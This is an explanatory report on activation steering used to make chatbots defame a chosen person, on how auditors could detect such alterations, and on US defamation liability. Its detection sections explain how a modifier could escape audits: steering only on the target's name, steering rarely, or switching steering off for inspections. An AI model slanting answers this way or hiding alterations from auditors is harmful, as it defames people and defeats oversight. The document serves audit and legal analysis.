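Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge. Their impersonation test involved speaking as Marie Curie, which is a different task from describing her, but it suggests that steering would not work well for teaching a model the details of a scandal. Steering had its largest advantage over prompting on hallucination, a trait a modifier might want to increase, where it raised the score by over 60 points more. This may be because chat models resist instructions to make things up, while steering bypasses that resistance.

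Steering made answers much less coherent and relevant than prompting did, with average scores of 49 and 44 against about 88 and 80. Bas and Novak edited only one layer of one small model, and their averages include strong settings, so a careful modifier might do better. But the modifier would also have to check each kind of task, because *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors lost much of their effect when models wrote summaries and emails instead of the kind of answers used to make the vectors.

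### The argument that steering adds little

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who can steer a model can also use the other methods on it.
2. The other methods control a portrayal at least as well.
3. They are cheap enough that steering would not bring in many new people.
4. They are about as hard to notice and to pin on someone.

If all four are true, removing steering from the world would prevent very few smears.

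Anyone who can edit a model's activations controls the software that runs it, and so also controls the prompt and has a copy of the weights.

The evidence on control also mostly favours the sceptic. An instruction or a fact edit can specify that Tolvick took a bribe in 2019, while no known steering experiment has made a model state a chosen falsehood about a person. The best objection is that steering has adjustable strength. A modifier who wants answers about Tolvick to be only slightly colder can lower the steering strength, whereas the instruction "be slightly cold" doesn't set exactly how cold they will be. Grok's prompts publicly had much stronger effects than intended, which shows the risk of relying on instructions.

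But the strength of other methods can be adjusted too. Serving software could add a hostile instruction to only one conversation in twenty. Researchers can also subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and add a fraction of the difference back to the original. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions such edits to weights, and notes that a steering vector's effect can weaken or even reverse on some inputs. Steering is therefore less dependable to adjust than it looks, although the adjustment is quick.

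Making a steering vector is less work than fine-tuning a model but more than writing a hidden instruction, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Steering might attract someone whose model refuses to follow a defamatory instruction and who does not want to retrain it. That group is probably small, because people already share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the added risk of their method insignificant compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

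All these methods also offer deniability. Someone who retrained a model or changed its prompt can blame hallucination as easily as someone who steered it, and the Gemma episode made that excuse more believable. In the Grok episodes, xAI blamed an employee and Musk blamed users, and outsiders could not fully check either claim because the company controlled the records. Steering makes denial slightly easier, because a modifier can switch it off and delete a few lines of code, but deleting a sentence from a prompt is just as quick.

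The strongest objection is that steering is harder for users to discover than a prompt. A user may coax a model into revealing its instructions, as happened with many chatbots, but steering adds no text to reveal. The sceptic can answer that fine-tuning leaves no text either, and that ordinary users miss many slants anyway. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on other companies, but this became clear only in a large statistical test. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it was deliberate. Even prompts can change without users seeing it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had Grok 4 rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science on two occasions in autumn 2025. On the website, its average score rose from 33 to 71 within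 two weeks with no new version announced, while the average through xAI's developer interface stayed at about 25.

Steering in the serving software changes neither the prompt nor the checkpoint, whereas a hidden instruction is in the prompt, and fine-tuning, fact edits and poisoning all change the checkpoint. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for voters, publishes its full prompt and invites anyone to confirm that its checkpoint is identical to the developer's release. Both checks could pass while the software steered every answer about Tolvick. They would also miss an instruction that the software secretly added after publication, but a user might get the model to repeat that instruction. Steering therefore adds most for a deployer who wants to appear open to inspection, and little for someone running an anonymous chatbot that nobody examines.

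## Whether an alteration can be detected

An investigator who suspects a company of steering answers about Tolvick has to find out whether the model has changed, whom the change concerns and whether someone intended it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If a chatbot's answers differ from the reference model's, the cause may be a smear, a new default prompt or a more compact way of storing the weights.

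Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, draw similar distinctions in an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. They record answers worse than the original model's only as a difference in behaviour, since a badly configured server could cause them. They report evidence of a swapped model only when a reseller's answers match a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about the reseller's intent.

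### Where an alteration can sit

An alteration can be in the model's weights, after fine-tuning or a fact edit, or in the serving software, which applies most steering and hidden instructions. It can also be in an added file, such as a LoRA adapter, which contains a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the original ones.

An auditor's access determines what they can see. With chat access, they can send questions and read answers, like any user. With the checkpoint, they can run the stored weights on their own computer and compare them with the original release. With access to the running system, they can read the code that serves users and record activations as the model answers.

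| Place | Chat access | Checkpoint | Running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Effects on answers | The changed numbers | The changed numbers and their effects |
| Added component file | Effects on answers | Nothing, unless the deployer also hands over the file | The file as the software loads it |
| Serving software | Effects on answers | Nothing | The code and the altered activations |

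An added component is the easiest alteration to study once an auditor has it, because the auditor can run the model with and without it. *Has this Fact been Edited?*, a 2024 study of edited models, leaves out editing methods that store new facts in separate modules because removing the module undoes the edit.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Suppose a company says that it serves Llama 3.1 8B unaltered. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could check this by chat. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the company and from a reference copy. For any two answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token, and then compute:

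difference = average matches within the reference's answers + average matches within the company's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, so the difference is close to zero. If the averages are 12 matches within each set and 9 between them, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the difference is at least 6.

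Gao and colleagues tested for alterations in models that they had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it typically detected an alteration in about three of four attempts. It detected one mild form of compression much less often. It always distinguished between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75 per cent of the time.

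In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differences were large. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's release as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A slightly colder portrayal of one senator would be a much smaller change, and a test of the whole model could not separate it from the other differences.

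Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. They detected the change more than half of the time after a single pass through the examples. Fine-tuning a model to smear Tolvick might therefore show up even on prompts that never mention her, but so might harmless changes, such as fine-tuning it to write better code.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, made monitoring much cheaper by looking for prompts for which a model's most likely first tokens are tied. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero, so it should always pick the most likely one. When tokens are tied, tiny rounding differences decide which one the endpoint returns, so the output varies between requests. Even a very small change to the model can break the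 tie.

Suppose an auditor has five prompts, each with two tied tokens, and sends each prompt three times. If the model has not changed, a prompt has a 1/4 chance of returning the same token all three times, and the chance that all five do so is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Getting that result from just fifteen one-token answers can therefore be strong evidence that the model has changed.

In laboratory tests by Chauvin and colleagues, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The method still scored 0.87 when they had fine-tuned a model for only one step. On commercial services, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the provider had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model. The method needs tied prompts, which they found on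 only 73 to 78 per cent of 131 endpoints.

Monitoring of this kind can detect only changes made after the monitoring begins, so it would miss a service that steered its model from the first day. It would also miss software that steers only when Tolvick comes up, because the tied prompts are random tokens that would never trigger the steering. The test from Gao and colleagues would work with prompts about her, but an auditor would have to think to ask about her.

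### Honest differences and false alarms

Even an honest company chooses a temperature, a default prompt and penalties for repetition, and it may not document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference. The method uses surprisal, a measure of how unlikely an answer is under the model that the company claims to run:

surprisal = −log(probability of the answer)

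A different setting usually shifts surprisal across the whole batch of answers, and the auditor can largely correct for this by finding the temperature that best fits the batch. Answers from another model remain unusually surprising after this correction, and the auditor counts them.

This might help to expose a service that alters only some of its conversations, but it would probably be less useful against a mild smear. The reference model could easily have written a slightly cold answer about Tolvick, so one such answer need not be surprising. Only the frequency of these answers would be suspicious.

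*KBF* (2026), which proposes another audit of resellers, warns that false alarms can implicate honest businesses. But the suspicion is often justified. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprint method, comparing their answers to specially written questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues note that a pass covers only the period of the test, because a reseller can later change the model behind an endpoint.

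### Testing for a slant on a chosen subject

These audits can show that a service differs from its reference, but they do not examine what it says about anyone. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a similar test to ideological slant. They had GPT-4o write five general questions on a subject such as religion, then collected a batch of answers before and after a change to the model's system prompt, with several answers to each question. Another model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings in each batch and measured how similar the two averages were. Then they shuffled the answers between the two batches many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produced averages as dissimilar as the real ones, they concluded that the prompt had changed.

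The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some altered prompts gave the model a religious belief. Others gave it a belief in a particular conspiracy theory and an instruction not to mention it, while the test questions were only about politics in general. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 real changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons with no change. Accuracy in individual experiments ranged from 95 to 100 per cent.

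The result is encouraging because the auditor did not need to know which conspiracy theory the prompt contained. But playing a believer may change a model's answers to many political questions, while steering it only against Tolvick may not. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt, on a few subjects. The method can also be too sensitive. They cite earlier work in which spelling mistakes in a prompt produced a detectable shift, so after an alarm someone would still have to read the answers to work out what had changed.

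### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor rates the tone of answers about Tolvick, and steering has lowered the average by 0.2 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, the average might fall from 3.0 to 2.8. No single answer would reveal this. The number of answers the auditor needs from each model is roughly:

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the shift in standard deviations, a depends on the risk of a false alarm the auditor will accept, and b depends on how reliably they want to catch a real shift. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a is 1.96, and for an 80 per cent chance of catching the shift, b is 0.84. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the result is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392, so the auditor needs about 390 answers from the suspect model and as many from the reference.

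The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 390 times would show only how the model answers that question, so the auditor should spread the answers over many questions.

Comparing Tolvick's shift with a similar senator's uses four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of answers needed for each average. If the tone of answers about Tolvick fell by 0.2 standard deviations more than the tone of answers about her colleague, detecting the difference would take about 780 answers from each model about each senator, or more than 3,100 in total.

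A modifier can make detection harder by steering less often. If the software makes answers about Tolvick one standard deviation colder, but in only one conversation out of twenty, the average falls by 0.05 standard deviations. The auditor would then need about 6,300 answers from each model.

An auditor who doesn't know who the target is needs many more answers. Testing 10,000 people at the 5 per cent level would produce about 500 false alarms. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5 per cent, the auditor can divide the level for each test by 10,000, which raises a to 4.56. They would then need about 1,460 answers per person, or 14.6 million from each model. At one answer a second, the suspect service would take about 170 days to produce its share.

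A two-stage search would need fewer answers, about 4.5 million from each model. The auditor could collect 390 answers about each person, then retest the 500 or so people who stood out, using fresh answers and a stricter level. But the auditor would have to catch the real target twice, which lowers the chance of success from 80 to 64 per cent. A senator who suspects that a chatbot treats her unfairly could test her own portrayal, but few organisations could routinely test everyone's.

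### Searching without a suspect

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to find a hidden preference without knowing its subject. They trained copies of a small Llama model to prefer either owls or the soft drink Fanta, and chose versions that rarely revealed the preference unless someone asked about animals or drinks. They then had Petri, a language model that audits other models by questioning them, chat with each version in 30 separate sessions. Petri identified the preference for owls in 37 per cent of sessions and the one for Fanta in 33 per cent. A second automated auditor identified them in 13 and 17 per cent, respectively.

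Talaei and colleagues improved on this with a method that needs more than chat access: it requires the original checkpoint and the suspect model's scores for every possible next token. They attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained it to reproduce those scores on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent one. The resulting model showed the preference much more clearly, and Petri identified owls in 70 per cent of sessions and Fanta in all of them.

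The method worked less well on a small Qwen3 model, where detection rose from 12 to 40 per cent for owls and from 8 to 47 per cent for Fanta. It depends on training having left a faint trace in the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Talaei and colleagues expect it to be weaker when a bias consists of many small differences instead of one strong one, and they name political framing as an untested case. Software that steered only answers about Tolvick would leave no trace in answers to unrelated prompts, so the method would have nothing to amplify.

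### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor who has the suspect checkpoint and the original release can subtract one set of weights from the other. If every difference is zero, the weights are unchanged. Otherwise, the pattern of differences may indicate how someone changed them.

Some edits leave a very regular pattern. One example is the removal of a direction from all the tables that write to the residual stream, as in Ferrando and colleagues' work on Gemma. Suppose the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and one of these tables has just two columns:

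| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| After removing d | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Difference | (1.8, 2.4) = 3d | (1.2, 1.6) = 2d |

Both differences point along d. An auditor who found the same direction in many tables could infer that someone had removed it, and could steer a clean copy of the model along it to learn what it does. The ROME edit used to make PoisonGPT should also be easy to spot, because it adds to a table the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. Compressing the model afterwards could obscure both patterns, since it slightly changes almost every weight.

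Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's can reveal what the training examples were about, though subtracting the weights does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them on false facts. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the differences between their activations on the first few tokens. They converted the average difference into related words and steered the fine-tuned model along it to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model began writing about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

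To test these clues, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked what each fine-tuned model had learned. GPT-5 could also send up to five prompts to the fine-tuned model and its original. It identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. Without the clues, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover, and GPT-5 described the training accurately enough to earn at least four of five points for 30 per cent of models with the clues and 1 per cent without them.

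Fine-tuning a model only on hostile answers about Tolvick would probably leave such a trace, but the trace weakens when the training data are more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the subject. Some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. A smear hidden in a large and varied training set could therefore be hard to find this way.

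Editing a fact can also leave traces. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used four editing methods to change facts in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It then trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's activations and next-token probabilities. Facts edited with ROME were the easiest to recognise, because the model gave them unusually high probabilities. Two other methods left subtler traces.

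These experiments included PoisonGPT's combination of model and method. But the classifier checks one fact at a time, so an auditor would have to suspect the claim about Yuri Gagarin, or a claim about Tolvick's taxes, before testing it. The researchers also left detecting facts changed by fine-tuning to later work.

### Inspecting the running system

Inspecting a model's checkpoint is not enough to detect an alteration, because the model's activations can be altered as it runs. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues gave the model LLaDA-8B questions that it could not answer from the information provided, such as which of two people to hire when neither's qualifications were known. The correct response was to decline to choose. The model picked members of one demographic group more often than members of the other, and altering its activations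 increased this gap from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points.

In Hashmi and colleagues' experiment on LLaDA, the weights and prompts stayed the same, so an auditor who inspected only those would find nothing. The researchers conclude that bias audits should also cover the serving software. The experiment involved demographic groups, not named people, and LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The size of the effect may therefore differ when an ordinary chatbot describes a senator, but an audit of only the weights and prompts would still miss a change made in the serving software.

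The alteration was still visible in the model's answers. The model correctly declined to choose in 48.1 per cent of responses, down from 76.3 per cent, and 7.8 per cent of its outputs were invalid, compared with none before. Someone who asked the same questions by chat before and after the alteration could have noticed a change that a full inspection of the checkpoint would have missed.

An auditor with access to the running system can look for the edit itself. Suppose that at some layer, the previous residual stream plus the outputs of attention and the MLP equals (3, 1), but the recorded new residual stream is (5.4, 4.2). Something has added (2.4, 3.2), which is four times the direction (0.6, 0.8). The auditor would then know the edit's layer, strength and direction, and could test that direction on an unedited copy of the model. In practice, they would have to allow for small rounding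 errors.

This works only if the auditor inspects the same system that users get. A large service runs on many servers, and the deployer could show the auditor one without steering or switch the steering off for the visit. If the software steers only when Tolvick comes up, the recorded activations would add up correctly on every other subject. The auditor therefore needs to read the code as well as record activations, and to have some proof that the public service runs that code.

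### Asking the model

Detection would be much simpler if a model could report that someone was steering it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, Lindsey steered Claude Opus 4.1 along a direction for text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

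Open-weight models are usually poor at detecting steering unless they are trained to do it. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that seven models without such training reported steering in at most 8 per cent of steered trials. After training, the best model reported it in 95.5 per cent of those trials, correctly named the concept used to steer it in 71.2 per cent, and never reported steering when there was none.

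The trained models still missed some steering. One of them, a version of Gemma 2, rarely detected weak steering, and detected at most 9 per cent of vectors that pointed in very different directions from those used in training. Training also reduced this model's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, though a milder version of the training recovered some of the loss. Detecting the steering did not help models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones.

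When a model reports steering, it may only have detected something unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed able to detect steering often reported it in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance.

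When a model is asked whether it has been altered, a "yes" can also be a side effect of the steering. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to questions in general, even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. A model that correctly detects an anomaly may still misidentify its content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which open models often gave made-up answers about which concept the experimenters had injected.

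When a chatbot is asked whether it is being steered, a "no" is no more reliable than a "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not anyone had steered it, although its output contained a hidden signal of the steering. Better prompts made the model's reports more accurate. But a deployer steering a chatbot against Tolvick would have no reason to use such prompts or a specially trained model, and could also alter the chatbot's answers about steering. If a chatbot says that someone is steering it against her, that is a reason to test it, but not evidence of who did what.

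### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | Whether the model has changed | Whom the change concerns | Whether someone intended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Yes, given a reference and prompts that trigger the change | A person the auditor thinks to test | No |
| Token scores and the original checkpoint | Yes, including some changes that chat rarely reveals | Sometimes, without a suspect in advance | No |
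| Suspect and original checkpoints | Yes for the weights, no for the serving software | Often after narrow fine-tuning, less often after varied training | Sometimes, if the edit is very specific |
| Running system | Yes, for the servers and period inspected | Yes, if the code names the person or the auditor tests the edit | Sometimes, with records of who made the change and why |

An auditor can locate an alteration by combining kinds of access. If chat tests show a shift against Tolvick, the checkpoint matches the release, and the service runs that checkpoint, the cause must be an added component, a hidden instruction or the serving software. If the shift also appears when the auditor runs the checkpoint on their own computer, it comes from the weights.

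Intent is harder to establish because the same edit can have an innocent explanation. Such an explanation is unlikely if the code steers the model towards hostility whenever a message contains "Tolvick". But if an omission could be a side effect of steering for something else, neither the code nor the activations can show whether the developer knew about it. An investigator would need the code's history, internal messages or the results of the developer's pre-release tests.

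## Who answers for a defamatory model

A judge can order a company to hand over the code history, messages and test results needed to establish intent, during the stage of a lawsuit that American lawyers call discovery. To reach that stage, the claimant must first choose a defendant and persuade the judge not to dismiss the case. Choosing a defendant is difficult with an open-weight model, because one company may have trained it, someone else altered it, a website hosted the file and another firm offered it to the public.

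No known defamation case concerns steering. The existing cases are about errors in commercial chatbots and search summaries. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports nine such claims filed in US courts by June 2026. Anyone predicting how a court would treat a steered model has to reason from those cases and from older rules for newspapers and bookshops.

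### The elements of defamation in an invented case

Suppose Petra Hallwin is running for a county council. A consultant who works for her rival steers an open-weight model to be hostile towards her and to guess when it has no facts. He builds the edit into the weights and uploads the checkpoint to a model-sharing site under an innocuous name. A small firm downloads it to run a chatbot about local affairs. When a resident asks whether Hallwin has ever been in trouble, the chatbot falsely answers that she went to prison in 2019 for embezzling from a school fund. The resident posts the answer on a town forum.

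The rules vary between countries and between American states. Knowing Machines' *Can I sue a GenAI company for defamation* gives a typical American list, which comes to six elements when split up:

| Element | Hallwin's case |
|---|---|
| A statement of fact | A prison sentence is a matter of record, whereas "unfit for office" would be an opinion |
| About an identifiable person | The answer names her |
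| Communicated to someone else | The resident read it, and so did members of the forum |
| False | Court records show no conviction |
| Made with the required fault | Depends on the defendant and what they knew |
| Causing harm | Some voters may have believed it |

The defendants would probably begin by denying that the chatbot stated a fact, since it warns users that it makes mistakes. A Georgia state court accepted a version of this argument in Walters v. OpenAI on 19 May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl had seen several warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the answer as fact. It also found no fault by OpenAI and no damages,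 either of which would have defeated the claim. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if such warnings are enough, nobody can win a case like this.

Other courts have been less willing to rely on warnings. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. She would not assume that readers had seen any particular warning, because she had no evidence of what Google showed them. A federal judge in Illinois took a similar view that September in Keene v. Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene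 Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

A warning that a model can make errors may be a weaker defence for someone who steered it. Users who expect occasional errors have no reason to expect that the chatbot was altered to accuse one candidate. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

Falsity is easy to show for an invented prison sentence but harder for an exaggeration. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI-generated claims that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but as far as The Volokh Conspiracy could tell, the court had found only that he failed to register an offering. American courts forgive small inaccuracies if the gist is true, so the parties could reasonably dispute whether a steered model's output was false if it only presented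 an accusation against Hallwin as a finding.

A shared name can also lead to a defamation claim. Battle v. Microsoft was about an answer that merged material on two men with similar names. Even if another Petra Hallwin had gone to prison, the candidate could still sue, provided readers took the answer to be about her.

Publication can be hard to prove because each chatbot answer may have only one reader. Starbuck described two people who had approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI. He also relied on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted both for the moment, because a Delaware complaint need only describe something possible. Hallwin could show publication more easily because the forum post has named readers.

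The forum also makes it easier for her to show harm. Walters conceded that he had suffered none. Starbuck alleged that he feared an attack on himself or his family, and Adams held that emotional distress was enough for the claim to continue, even under the stricter law of Starbuck's home state, Tennessee.

### Fault and actual malice

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in New York Times v. Sullivan protects even false statements about public officials unless the speaker acted with "actual malice". The Court later extended the rule to public figures and candidates, so it would apply to Hallwin. To show actual malice, she would have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The defendant's hatred of her would not be enough, though it could be evidence of a motive to lie.

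If the target were a private person, such as her unpaid campaign treasurer, negligence would usually be enough. This lower standard may also help Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in March 2025, together with four of its officers. They allege that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports their claim that none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota courts because Google had missed a deadline. No known ruling yet addresses whether Google was at fault.

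Ordinary hallucination rarely involves anyone who knew that a particular statement was false. Adams explained that when the defendant is a company, the claimant has to prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer to Riehl would be wrong. He argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was itself negligent. The Georgia court replied that that standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took.

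Hallwin's consultant is in a different position because he chose her as the target and then chose the edit. If the code contains her name, she can connect the alteration to a person without having to search a large company for someone who knew. His test results could be even more damaging, because if he saw the altered model output made-up convictions and uploaded it anyway, he at least suspected that other people would get falsehoods from it.

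Steering a model towards hostility is evidence of a motive, but the consultant might honestly believe that everything bad about Hallwin is true. Steering it to guess when it has no facts is better evidence of recklessness, because he must have known that the guesses had no basis. He could say that he never intended the embezzlement story in particular, since no known experiment has used steering to make a model state a chosen lie about a person. That defence seems weak if he deliberately made false accusations more likely, but no court has considered it.

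All of this depends on finding the alteration. Someone with only a screenshot has what looks like an ordinary hallucination case, and may lose for the same reasons Walters did. Even someone who finds the code must eventually prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

### A chatbot's account of its own motives

Starbuck had no internal documents when he sued, but he alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google asked the court to disregard the alleged admission, suggesting that manipulative prompts had produced it. It had also objected to the chatbot's count of users, arguing that Starbuck could not rely on that figure while insisting that the chatbot routinely made things up about him.

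Adams called the theory "sensational" but let the allegation stand and left it for discovery. She reasoned that, without evidence about what the system can do, the court could not rule out that it had examined its own design and reported it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also considers what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker".

In the introspection experiments, models' reports of their own steering were unreliable. If a chatbot generates text saying that someone engineered it against Hallwin, that text should therefore count for little at trial, though it could justify asking for the code.

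The Delaware ruling is also a weak guide to what other courts will do. Adams had to decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, whereas federal courts require a complaint to be plausible. Another of Starbuck's arguments is easier to defend. His lawyers sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came on 14 August. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible employees did nothing, he may be able to prove actual malice without relying on the chatbot.

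### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating a website or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people defamed on social media usually have to sue whoever wrote the post. The protection does not cover anyone even partly responsible for creating the information.

Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text. That reading fits the statute's wording, since no outside author wrote the sentence about Hallwin, but the point is not settled. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss the case, and it assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. In Bouck, a federal court in California let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful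 content, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that the ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts.

Who is liable for a defamatory output may depend on how the system produces text. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) distinguishes extractive systems, which take passages from other people's documents, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase and combine them. An extractive search tool that quotes a newspaper looks more like a website carrying someone else's words than a chatbot does when it invents a prison sentence for someone.

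Steering should further weaken the protection for the person who did it, because they helped shape the content. The firm that unknowingly deployed the consultant's model could argue that the false information came from him, in the model's weights, and that the firm only carried it. Hallwin would answer that no false sentence existed until the firm's own computer generated it.

### From the developer to the user

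The company that trained the original model has a strong defence because it did not make the alteration and cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The Georgia court's reasoning about known error rates would also help it. Its defence is weaker if the original model makes the same accusation, particularly on a service the company runs itself, as Google did when Gemma generated a false allegation against Senator Blackburn. Henderson and his co-authors argue that a company's design decisions can change its liability, and whether a model declines to answer or guesses is partly a design decision.

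Comparing the two versions could help a court to divide responsibility. Suppose that the original accuses Hallwin of a crime in 2 of every 100 answers to some question and the consultant's version does so in 30. If the alteration only adds accusations, the share of them that it caused is:

share = (30 − 2) / 30 = 0.93

The steering therefore very probably caused the accusation that the resident read. If the consultant had raised the rate only from 2 to 3, steering would account for one third of the accusations, and this one would probably have appeared anyway. Subtle steering is harder to detect and, even once detected, harder to blame for a particular answer.

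The consultant is the natural defendant, but he never sent the answer to anyone. Courts often hold the source of a defamatory statement responsible when others repeat it as the source expected. The consultant supplied a file that makes a model tend to produce such statements, and a judge would have to decide whether that is close enough to being the source of one. He may also be anonymous. In Doe v. Cahill (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to unmask an online critic, and the state's supreme court required the councilman first to produce evidence for the parts of his claim within his control. Under that rule, before learning the consultant's identity, Hallwin would have to show that the answer was false and came from his file.

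The firm is the easiest defendant to find, and its software sent the answer. But it probably did not know the statement was false until Hallwin complained, so she could not prove actual malice. Her treasurer could argue that the firm was negligent to use a checkpoint from an unknown uploader without comparing it with the original. Walters, however, lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and nobody has established what a careful deployer of open-weight models does. Goldman notes that a large company effectively sets the industry standard by which a court judges it, while smaller firms may fall short of that standard. Hallwin's case would be simplest if the firm had steered the model itself, because the same defendant would have published the statement and intended the slant.

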